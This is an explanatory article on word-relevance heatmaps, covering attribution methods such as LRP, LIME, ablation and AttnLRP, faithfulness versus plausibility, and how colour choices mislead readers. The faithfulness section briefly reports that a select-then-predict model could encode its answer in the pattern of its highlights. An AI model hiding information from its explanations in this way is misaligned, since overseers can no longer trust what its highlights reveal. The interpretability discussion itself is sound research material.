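# Word-relevance heatmaps: inspecting single documents and judging whether an explanation is correct

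## What a word-relevance heatmap shows and what it is used to check

A word-relevance heatmap is a copy of a text in which the colour behind each word shows how much that word contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. In the mid-2010s, researchers began making these heatmaps for neural networks that process text, after similar work that coloured the pixels of images. People use them to find out what a model relies on, and often also to judge whether the method that produced the colours works. Using the same heatmap for both purposes causes a good deal of confusion.

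The simplest case is a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, or classes. It reads a document as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. An attribution method gives each token a number, its relevance, for its contribution to one of those scores. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the result as a list **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of the i-th of n tokens. Different methods produce different estimates for the same model and text.

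Suppose a classifier has to choose between medicine, space and motorcycles, and gives the sentence "The nurse treated the dizzy astronaut" a score of 2.4 for medicine. An attribution method might divide that score like this (the numbers are invented):

| Word | The | nurse | treated | the | dizzy | astronaut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to "medicine" | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
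| Colour | none | strong red | medium red | none | medium red | medium blue |

The red words raised the medicine score and the blue word lowered it. The six numbers add up to 2.4, a total that only some attribution methods guarantee. The target is the output being explained, here the medicine score. A heatmap is nearly meaningless unless its target is named, because the colors can change with the target even when the sentence and the model stay the same. With space as the target, "astronaut" would probably turn red and "nurse" blue.

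A language model produces text one token at a time and has no classes, so the target is usually the score of one possible next token. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive target, which is the score of the wrong token that the model produced minus the score of the right one. Red words are then those that favoured the wrong token over the right one.

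### Heatmaps and ranked word lists

The same scores can also be shown as a list of words ranked by relevance. A heatmap keeps each word in its original place, so a reader can see that a red "ride" refers to a shuttle and not a motorcycle, and that the same word counted heavily in one line and not at all in another. Scores are hard to compare precisely on a heatmap, since few people can tell from two shades of red that one score is twice the other. Heatmaps of long documents are also hard to read. The records of AI agents at work that Tan and colleagues analysed averaged more than 12,000 tokens, far more than anyone can take in at a glance.

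A ranked list shows words' relevance scores from largest to smallest, but leaves out the sentences the words came from. If "bad" is at the top of the list for a positive film review, the reader has to return to the text to find that the reviewer wrote "not bad". However, a list can combine scores from many documents, which a heatmap cannot do.

Both displays also leave out how words interact. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" in the claim matters because the same name occurs in the evidence, and a separate score for each occurrence cannot show that match.

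### Where the pictures came from

Early text heatmaps used gradients. A neural network represents each word as a row of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast an output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, computed gradients for a network that classified film reviews, used them to rank the sentences of each review, and printed the top sentences in colour. To check the ranking without relying on how the result looked, they gave a separate, simpler classifier only the top fifth of each review's sentences. It was right 82.7% of the time, against 83.0% with the full review and 73.2% with a random fifth. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, drew gradient heatmaps of single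 sentences such as "I hate the movie", with one row for each word and one cell for each number in its embedding.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes copies of a document with words removed at random, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a weighted sum of words to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues showed them as a bar chart beside the highlighted text.

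*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to text. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network to the words, dividing it at each layer among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. The paper's classifier sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of messages from twenty online discussion groups. The heatmaps showed words that supported the target class in red and words that counted against it in blue. The gradient methods of the time could not make that distinction because they kept only the size of the gradient, not its sign.

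*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), a longer paper by the same group, describes the procedure in four steps: turning the words into embeddings, running the network forwards to get the class scores, passing the chosen score back through the network, and adding up the relevance that reaches the numbers in each word's embedding. In 2026, Tan and colleagues used a method descended from LRP to study language models' errors, and found the heatmaps informative for some errors and unhelpful for others.

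### What readers want to know

People use word-relevance heatmaps to check whether a model uses sensible evidence, to check whether the attribution method represents the model correctly, or to decide whether to act on a single output, such as a diagnosis or a rejected application.

When all goes well, heatmaps are most useful for answering the question about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless anywhere else. The word counts are as important as the explanation, since they support the same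 conclusion without relying on LIME.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single output from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a user who does not know the right answer and takes the highlighted words as advice. If the highlights fall on punctuation and words like "the", the user trusts the answer less. That is reasonable only if the highlights are accurate, which the user cannot check.

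It is easiest to reason in a circle when using heatmaps to judge the explanation method. Arras and colleagues present their heatmaps as a validation of LRP, but also use them to argue that a neural network picks out relevant words better than an older kind of classifier. Crediting LRP for a sensible-looking map assumes that the model is sensible, while blaming the older classifier for an odd-looking map assumes that LRP is accurate, so each inference assumes what the other is meant to establish. Arras and colleagues also provide independent evidence by deleting words in order of relevance and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls.

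### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for separating these questions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. On this view, a heatmap is a claim about which words mattered more than others, and that claim can be convincing, accurate, both or neither.

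Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept predictions with highlighted content words and reject the others, so their decisions would improve even though the highlights were random. Sun accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a third quality alongside the other two.

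The definition of faithfulness is looser than it sounds, since nobody can observe a network's "reasoning process" and compare the heatmap with it, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which scores are faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, for instance by masking a word, and if the model's training included such altered inputs. This makes faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, which seems right, and allows for degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg also favor treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

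Even a perfectly faithful highlight can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution examined models with two parts, one that selects words and one that makes a prediction from them. The highlight is faithful by construction because the second part receives only the selected words. Yet a separate classifier given only the positions of the highlighted words could predict one such model's output on film reviews 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The design allows a model to pass its answer along in the pattern of highlights, though this result does not prove that this one did.

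The distinction also applies when a language model explains its own answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) discusses models that list the important words in their input, such as "boring" in "The movie was boring but visually ok". The model generates this list as text, and because it was trained on human writing, the list is likely to sound right whether or not "boring" led to the answer.

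### The four combinations

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to mark incoming letters as urgent or routine, and it marks the letter "Severe chest pain since Monday. Ward 7" as urgent. The model may rely on "chest pain", or it may rely on "Ward 7" because nearly all the letters from that ward in its training data were urgent. A heatmap of the letter could also highlight either phrase.

| | Heatmap colours "chest pain" | Heatmap colours "Ward 7" |
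|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on "chest pain"** | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible |
| **Model relies on "Ward 7"** | Unfaithful but plausible | Faithful but implausible |

A doctor who looks at the heatmap can judge whether the explanation is convincing, but not whether it matches what the model did. If "chest pain" is red, the model may be good and the explanation accurate, or the model may miss heart attacks and the explanation may hide this. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that the worst case is an explanation that is both convincing and wrong. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model reached it.

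If the heatmap marks "Ward 7" in red, the model may be relying on a shortcut that its accuracy figures concealed. The heatmap would then be very useful to the hospital, even though it looks like a failure. But the attribution method may be at fault instead, and the developers could spend a month looking for a bias that does not exist.

### Where an odd heatmap comes from

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found no practical test that could distinguish errors in a model from errors in the attribution method. Altering the input and observing the output added another possible source of error, because a network may respond unusually to inputs unlike its training data. So they relied on axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. For example, if the input differs from a neutral baseline in only one feature and the output also differs,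 that feature must get a nonzero score. Axioms can be used to rule out a method, but not to explain why a particular heatmap looks wrong. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) still describes separating model errors from method errors as a central obstacle to designing attribution methods.

The atheism classifier's reliance on "Posting" was a fault in the model, but Li and colleagues found a case where the heatmap was at fault. The simplest of their three networks classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. When they gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently answered positive, so the negative verdict must have come from "I hate the movie". Yet the heatmap highlighted the second clause and gave "I hate the movie" almost no relevance. Li and colleagues attributed this to the gradient, which only roughly approximates each word's contribution.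 Without the extra experiment, the heatmap would have suggested that the network had lost information from the beginning of the sentence by the time it reached the end.

The way a heatmap is displayed and read can also create a false impression, even when its scores are faithful to the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers sentences with randomly chosen colour intensities and asked how important a given word was to the model. The crowdworkers' answers varied with the word's length, although the colour alone indicated its importance. Random colours were a reasonable choice because a model's reasoning may make no sense, in which case an accurate heatmap of it would make no sense either.

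The same applies to heatmaps that look fine, but nobody investigates those. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) describes comparing scores with human expectation as a confirmation bias that is hard to correct, because there is no record of the model's true reasoning to compare them with instead.

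## How a model's output is divided among words

An attribution method turns the model's output, a single number, into one number for each word. The network itself doesn't determine how to do this. If a score rises only when "chest" and "pain" occur together, the rise has to be divided between the two words, and different methods divide it differently. Two heatmaps of the same output can therefore disagree without any fault in the model.

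### Layer-wise relevance propagation, step by step

The newsgroup classifier of Arras and colleagues is a good place to start, because it has few layers and LRP needs only a simple rule for each. It is a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small pattern detectors, or filters, at every position in the text. It turns a post into class scores in four steps:

1. It replaces each word with its embedding, in this case 300 numbers from a ready-made table known as word2vec.
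2. Each of 800 filters moves along the text with a window two words wide. At each position it multiplies the 600 numbers in the window by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and turns any negative result into zero.
3. A max-pooling layer keeps each filter's largest response and discards the others.
4. For each of the twenty classes, the last layer multiplies the 800 remaining responses by that class's weights and adds them up with another bias. The result is the class score.

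Classifiers usually convert these scores into probabilities that add up to one, but LRP starts from the score before this conversion. Unlike the score, the probability of medicine can rise merely because the score for space has fallen. LRP sets the relevance of every class except the target to zero, so each target requires its own backward pass.

The last layer is a sum, and LRP divides the score in proportion to the terms of that sum. Filter j has the response xⱼ and the weight wⱼₖ for class k. If every filter takes an equal share of the bias bₖ, filter j contributed

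zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ/800

and receives the relevance

Rⱼ = Rₖ · zⱼₖ / (the sum of zⱼₖ over all filters).

Dividing by a sum can produce enormous shares when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Arras and colleagues therefore add a stabilising term, ε = 0.01, which pushes the sum away from zero. They also spread this term over the filters so that the shares still add up to the whole. ε has to stay small because a larger value makes the shares more equal, and an infinitely large one would give every filter the same amount.

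At the max-pooling layer, LRP gives all of a filter's relevance to the window where the filter's response was largest. It then applies the proportional rule again to divide that relevance among the 600 numbers that represent the window's two words. A word's score is the sum of the relevance assigned to its 300 numbers.

The 2.4 points for medicine in "The nurse treated the dizzy astronaut" could have come from three filters like these, with invented numbers and no biases:

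| Filter | Winning window | Response | Weight for medicine | Relevance | Division between the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "nurse treated" | 4.6 | +0.5 | +2.3 | nurse +1.5, treated +0.8 |
| B | "the dizzy" | 1.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 | the 0.0, dizzy +0.9 |
| C | "dizzy astronaut" | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | dizzy 0.0, astronaut −0.8 |

In filter A, "nurse" supplied 3.0 of the response of 4.6 and "treated" supplied 1.6, so "nurse" receives 1.5 of the 2.3 points and "treated" receives 0.8. Filter C responds to "astronaut" and has a negative weight for medicine, which makes "astronaut" blue. A word can also turn blue by lowering the response of a filter that has a positive weight for the class.

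Two of these steps can leave a word blank for reasons a reader would not guess. Adding up a word's 300 numbers lets large positive and negative amounts cancel out. Max-pooling gives exactly zero to any word outside all the winning windows, even an obviously medical word whose windows scored only slightly lower than a similar phrase elsewhere in the post. Arras and colleagues attribute the sparseness of their network's heatmaps to max-pooling.

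### Conservation and the bias

At every layer of this network, the relevance scores add up to the score of the target class. This property, called conservation, means that relevance is measured in the same unit as the class score, so "nurse" accounts for 1.5 of the 2.4 points. Conservation constrains only the total, so a method that gave all 2.4 points to "The" would also satisfy it.

Biases complicate this division because no word contributed them. A bias is a constant that the model learned in training and adds for every document. One option is to share it among the words, which makes the word scores add up to the output but includes in them an amount that did not come from the words. Both 2016 papers on LRP for text, including the shorter one by Arras and colleagues, do this. The other option is to give the bias its own share of the relevance, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) do in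 *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They note that the word scores then add up exactly to the output only if every bias in the model is zero, and that setting the biases to zero is a handy way to check the code.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, the older kind of model that Arras and colleagues compared with their network. It represents a document by one number xᵢ for each distinct word, which is the word's frequency adjusted for how common the word is across the collection. For each class it has a weight wᵢ for every word and a single bias b, and the class score is the sum of all the wᵢxᵢ plus b. The LRP score of a word is

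Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + b/D,

where D is the number of non-zero features, meaning the distinct words of the document that the classifier knows. Here is an invented document of four words, with space as the target and a bias of −0.60. Each word takes a quarter of the bias, or −0.15.

| Word | Value xᵢ | Weight wᵢ | Contribution wᵢxᵢ | Relevance wᵢxᵢ + b/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orbit | 0.60 | +2.0 | +1.20 | +1.05 |
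| launch | 0.50 | +0.6 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| time | 0.50 | +0.1 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| price | 0.05 | −2.0 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| **Sum** | | | **+1.45** | **+0.85** |

The relevances add up to 0.85, the classifier's score for space, so conservation holds. But the heatmap colours "time" blue, as a word that counted against space, even though it raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85.

This shift is smaller in longer documents. With a hundred distinct words, each would take only −0.006 of the same bias, and few would change colour. All the words in a document shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same and only the point where red turns into blue moves. The order can change, however, in a ranked list that combines documents of different lengths. A word with a contribution of 0.30 scores 0.15 in the four-word document and 0.294 in the longer one.

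If the bias were not divided among the words, the heatmap would show the plain contributions, and "time" would be faintly red. The word scores would add up to 1.45, and a caption would have to mention the −0.60 assigned to the bias. This seems better for a heatmap whose colours are supposed to separate the words for a class from the words against it. In the convolutional network the biases are harder to follow, because they enter at two layers and LRP spreads the filters' biases over 600 numbers at a time.

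### Steepness and contribution

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores each input number by its squared gradient:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)².

Here f is the model's output, and a word's score is the sum of the squared partial derivatives of f over the dimensions of the word's embedding. The gradient measures how steeply f changes, and squaring removes the sign, so the scores don't distinguish words that support the class from words that oppose it. The scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is a poor measure of how much evidence the model found for the class.

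For the linear classifier, the squared gradient is wᵢ². In the example, "orbit" and "price" both score 4.00, although "orbit" added 1.20 points and "price" took away 0.10. "Launch" scores 0.36 and "time" 0.01. Because wᵢ² doesn't depend on the values xᵢ, these words would get the same scores in every document, however often they occurred. The squared gradient correctly shows which inputs the classifier's score is most sensitive to, but it is a poor explanation of where the 0.85 points came from.

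Gradient times input fixes much of this by multiplying each input number by its gradient, without squaring, and adding up the products for each word. For the linear classifier, the result is wᵢxᵢ, the signed contribution. For any other model, the method treats the function as if it continued in a straight line from the current input, which can make the scores badly wrong. Suppose a model's urgency score rises with the number of symptoms in a letter and levels off after three. In a letter with six symptoms, the gradient is zero, so every symptom gets a score of zero, even though the letter would not be urgent without them.

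LRP and gradient times input are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. The 2025 paper by Arras and colleagues proves that they agree on any layer that computes a weighted sum, provided that LRP uses no stabiliser and lets the bias keep its share. Suppose that an output neuron's relevance is its value times its gradient, Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient of an input neuron is gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. Multiplying by the neuron's value zᵢ and replacing gⱼ with Rⱼ/zⱼ gives

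zᵢgᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,

which is the proportional rule of LRP.

The remaining layers of the newsgroup network add no difference between LRP and gradient times input, because gradients, like relevance, pass only through the winning window at max-pooling. On that network, LRP is therefore gradient times input plus a treatment of the biases and a small stabiliser. Its advantage over sensitivity analysis probably comes mostly from multiplying by the input and keeping the sign. Passing relevance back from layer to layer matters more in networks where LRP and gradient times input give different results.

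### Removing words and watching the output

A more direct approach is to take a word out and run the model again. Word ablation, or leave-one-out, scores word i as

f(x) − f(x without word i).

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses ablation as the reference that faster methods should approximate. Ablation depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two programs that compute the same function always get the same scores. On the linear classifier, ablation gives 1.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.10, the same scores as gradient times input and LRP with the bias kept separate, because these methods differ only when words interact.

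Interactions also make ablation scores hard to interpret. If a review contains two negative words and either is enough for a negative verdict, removing just one doesn't change the verdict, so both score zero. If the verdict needs both words, removing either one changes it, so each gets full credit. Ablation scores therefore don't add up to a fixed total.

Testing a model without a word requires deciding what the network receives in its place. Arras and colleagues set the word's embedding to zero in their deletion experiments, while You and colleagues block the model's access to the token. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) replace the word with the placeholder for unknown words. With any of these methods, part of the change in output may come from the unusual input rather than the word's absence.

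LIME removes many words at once, which lets it pick up some of what single deletions miss. For each altered copy of the document, it first draws at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It gives each copy the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. It then looks for the weighted sum of words g that makes the total of

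weight × (f − g)²

over all the copies as small as possible, where f is the classifier's output for a copy. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the sum to K words, so that people can take it in. A regression technique known as the lasso, which drives weak weights to zero, selects the K words, and an ordinary least-squares fit then sets their weights.

In a LIME heatmap, a blank word may have had some influence but just missed the top K. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together and gives them one score, so the heatmap cannot show that the word mattered in one sentence but not in another. LIME explains the probability of a class, while LRP explains the score before the model converts it to a probability.

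Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't behave much like a weighted sum even on texts close to the document, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. For example, no single weight for "bad" can make it harmful alone and helpful after "not". They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. This is good advice because a poor fit is a warning even when the highlighted words look sensible.

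The other drawback is computing time. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 altered copies, it took less than three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network. Word ablation needs one run of the model for each token, or about 12,000 runs for an average record of the AI agents that Tan and colleagues studied. LRP needs one forward and one backward run however long the text is, which is a large part of its appeal for language models.

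### Transformers and attention

The proportional rule assumes that a layer adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also compute some of their weights from the text itself. They do this in attention layers, which move information between tokens. For every token, an attention layer computes three rows of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a match score. A function called softmax turns the match scores into positive attention weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. In matrix form, with d as the length of a key,

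A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV.

Attribution is awkward here because the designers of a method have to decide whether directing attention counts as a contribution, and if so, how large a one. In *AttnLRP*, for example, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) gave the language model LLaMA 2-7b a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high the climbers got in 1922. The height in the passage supplies the content of the answer and reaches the output through the values. The "1922" in the question presumably helps direct attention to the right height, which depends on queries and keys.

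Ali and colleagues proved that plain gradient times input breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer. In attention layers, the error grows as the match scores and the tokens' content vary together more strongly. Some error is almost inevitable because the layer computes the match scores from that content.

The damage is worse in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard spread. The share of relevance that gets through such a layer is

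1 − Var/(Var + ε),

where Var is the variance of the layer's inputs and ε is a tiny constant. With typical values of 1 and 0.000001, about a millionth is left. The reason is intuitive. Gradient times input measures what happens when all the inputs grow in proportion, and a normalisation layer undoes exactly that kind of growth. For one transformer that classified images of digits, Ali and colleagues found that the total of the scores tended to fall as the output rose.

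To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. An attention layer then becomes a sum with fixed weights, and the ordinary LRP rule applies. A programmer can mark those quantities as constants in a few lines of code, then run gradient times input on the result. The scores then nearly add up to the output, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps to biases.

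The drawback is that queries and keys get no relevance. This version of LRP shows which tokens supplied the content, given where the attention went, but not why it went there. In the Everest example, "1922" gets no relevance for directing attention to the right height, though it can still get some for its own content that reached the output.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also passes relevance back through the attention weights. This requires two new rules, one for products and one for softmax.

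When a layer multiplies two numbers, AttnLRP gives each half of the relevance. The argument for equal shares is that a product becomes zero if either factor does, so neither contributes more to the result. Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a joint gain, give the same split when the comparison point is zero. Halving also preserves the total relevance, which would double if the ordinary rule were applied separately to the attention weights and the values, because each would receive the full amount.

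Half of the relevance thus goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The second half then has to pass through softmax. For a match score xᵢ with the attention weight sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · ΣR′),

where R′ᵢ is the relevance that has reached the attention weight sᵢ and ΣR′ is the total over all the tokens. This is gradient times input for the softmax function.

If two tokens have match scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives them attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the first weight has received a relevance of 1.00 and the second has received none. AttnLRP's softmax rule then passes 2 × (1.00 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first match score and nothing to the second. The remaining 0.76 goes to no token, so AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance.

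Achtibat and colleagues deliberately allow this loss of relevance. When all match scores are zero, softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so, much like a bias, it produces a nonzero output from zero input. In their view, this hidden bias absorbs the missing relevance, so none is unaccounted for. Some papers describe AttnLRP as conserving relevance and others do not, depending on whether they count the bias. A heatmap shows only words, so its values do not add up to the model's output.

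Earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced the total to be correct by sharing the hidden bias among the tokens or by passing relevance through softmax unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues show that both approaches can assign relevance to a match score of exactly zero. The next step back divides by that score, with only a tiny stabiliser to prevent division by zero, so the result becomes extremely large. In the Everest example, AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4, while the forced versions produced numbers so large that the heatmaps looked like random noise. Leaving the hidden bias out of the calculation is also possible, but it can reverse the signs of the scores.

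Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP to study language models' errors because they judged it more faithful than the alternatives, accepting the same trade-off. Their contrastive target changes only the starting value of the backward pass.

*Revisiting LRP* reports that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encoding, the part of the model that represents where each token stands in the text. This also breaks conservation, and the heatmap loses whatever relevance belonged to a token's position.

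### When the same function gets different scores

Splitting products equally has a stranger consequence, which You and colleagues show with the function x₁x₂x₃. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4 the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers and then the third, or multiply the last two and then the first. The output is the same, but the scores differ:

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
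|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split, all three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Ablation | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The third row follows from the general form of AttnLRP's rule, which gives each of N factors 1/N of the relevance. All three equal splits conserve relevance, so conservation is not enough to determine which is right. Ablation scores don't depend on how the program groups the factors, because setting any factor to zero makes the whole product zero, but they add up to three times the output.

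To test whether this matters beyond toy arithmetic, You and colleagues built two small networks that computed the same function of an image but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and they hardly correlated with ablation scores in either network. These networks had no softmax, which comes between the multiplications in an ordinary transformer and prevents such a direct comparison. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the rule, but it does not measure how inaccurate heatmaps of real language models are.

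You and colleagues also tested BERT, an older language model, on sentences from film reviews. LRP with constant attention weights had a correlation of 0.52 with ablation, compared with only 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The sentence result is odd because ablation lets attention change, yet the method that holds attention fixed agreed with it better. They attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the gradient and so captures only small changes, while removing a word is a large one. Ablation is also an imperfect measure of what the model relies on, and AttnLRP did better in tests by Achtibat and colleagues that removed tokens one after another.

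### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | Shows sign? | Scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | How does the output divide if each layer passes it back in proportion to contributions? | Yes | The output, apart from any share the biases keep |
| Sensitivity analysis | For which words would a small change in the embedding alter the output fastest? | No | The squared length of the gradient |
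| Gradient times input | What would each word contribute if the model were a straight line from this point? | Yes | The output for a linear model without a bias, otherwise often not |
| Word ablation | How much does the output change if only this word disappears? | Yes | No fixed total |
| LIME | Which few words best predict the class probability across copies with words missing? | Yes | No fixed total |
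| LRP with constant attention | Given where the attention went, which tokens supplied the content? | Yes | The output, apart from biases |
| AttnLRP | Which tokens supplied the content or influenced where the attention went? | Yes | The output, apart from biases and what softmax absorbs |

The methods can give very different answers even for a tiny model. Suppose a classifier has a single filter that responds with 3.0 to "awful" and 2.9 to "terrible", and its score for a negative review is the larger of the two responses. For a review that contains both words, LRP gives 3.0 to "awful" and 0 to "terrible". Ablation gives "awful" 0.1, because removing it lowers the score to 2.9, and gives "terrible" 0, because removing it leaves the score unchanged. LIME would give them 1.55 and 1.45 if it explained the score and weighted all four combinations of the two words equally. None of these numbers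 is wrong, because "awful" did produce the score, but "terrible" alone would have produced nearly the same one.

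## From scores to colours, and how people misread them

An attribution method gives each word a score, and someone has to decide how to show those scores as colours. The reader then judges from the colours how much each word mattered. Both steps can go wrong even when the scores are perfectly faithful to the model.

### Choices between the scores and the picture

Anyone who draws a heatmap has to settle several questions:

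- What is the target, and what do red and blue mean for it?
- How do the scores of word pieces become one score per word?
- Do negative scores keep their sign?
- Which score gets the strongest colour?
- Does the picture show every score or only the highest ones?
- What happens to special tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of a text?

Red usually marks the words that supported the output, whether or not the output was right. A reader who takes red to mean "good evidence" will therefore read a contrastive heatmap of a language model's error backwards.

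Language models often split long words into pieces, so a word's score has to be combined from the scores of its pieces. Suppose a model reads "dizziness" as "dizz", with a relevance of +2.0, and "iness", with −0.5, and reads "pain" as a single token with +1.2. Adding the pieces' scores gives "dizziness" 1.5, which ranks it above "pain", while averaging them gives 0.75, which ranks it below. Adding seems the better default for a method like LRP, because the word scores then have the same total as the token scores. But it also lets opposite signs cancel, so a word whose pieces scored +3 and −3 would score 0 and look irrelevant.

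There are at least four ways to treat the sign. Here they are for some of the words in "The nurse treated the dizzy astronaut", with medicine as the target and each colour as a percentage of the strongest shade:

| Treatment | nurse (+1.5) | treated (+0.8) | the (0.0) | astronaut (−0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sign | 100% red | 53% red | white | 53% blue |
| Drop the sign | 100% red | 53% red | white | 53% red |
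| Set negative scores to zero | 100% red | 53% red | white | white |
| Add 0.8 to every score, so that the lowest is zero | 100% red | 70% red | 35% red | white |

Only the first row shows that "astronaut" counted against medicine. Dropping the sign makes "astronaut" look like evidence for medicine, as strong as "treated". Shifting all the scores upwards colours "the", even though it contributed nothing.

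The way researchers handle negative scores can also change the result of an experiment. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used attribution scores that linked words to parts of an image, and tested whether the scores predicted where people looked before the sentence named the object. The effect appeared for all four models when negative scores were set to zero, for three when the researchers shifted the scores, and for only two when they applied softmax, which squeezed the scores close together. The paper concludes that negative scores were unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task. This finding doesn't justify dropping them from a classifier's heatmap, where readers are often looking for evidence against a class.

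Some heatmaps show only the highest scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) marks the top 10% of tokens "for readability" and leaves the rest blank. In a review of 200 tokens, the token with the 20th-highest score looks as important as the top-scoring one, and the 21st looks as irrelevant as the last. A fixed percentage also means that some tokens are always highlighted, even if none mattered much. Readers may also dislike the loss of detail. In the user study of *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), participants preferred a graded heatmap of the question to an all-or-nothing mask.

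### Scaling and special tokens

The strongest colour usually goes to the highest score in the document. For example, we could use heatmaps to explain the "urgent" score that the hospital classifier from earlier gives two letters, one about chest pain and one about an appointment. The highest relevance might be 8.0 in one letter and 0.4 in the other (invented numbers).

| Letter | Word | Relevance | Colour, scaled to the letter's own maximum | Colour, scaled to 8.0 for both letters |
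|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | chest | 8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Chest pain | Monday | 0.4 | 5% | 5% |
| Appointment | appointment | 0.4 | 100% | 5% |
| Appointment | confirm | 0.2 | 50% | 2.5% |

Because each letter's colours are scaled to its own maximum relevance, both heatmaps contain a fully red word. A doctor who sees them side by side would think "appointment" was as strong a reason for urgency as "chest", although its relevance was only a twentieth as large. "Monday" has the same relevance as "appointment", but it is nearly white while "appointment" is bright red.

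A shared scale makes the documents comparable but leaves the appointment letter almost blank, so the reader can no longer see which of its words mattered most. It therefore suits comparisons between documents, while scaling to the document's maximum is better for questions about one document. Printing the largest score beside the heatmap is easy and would help in both cases.

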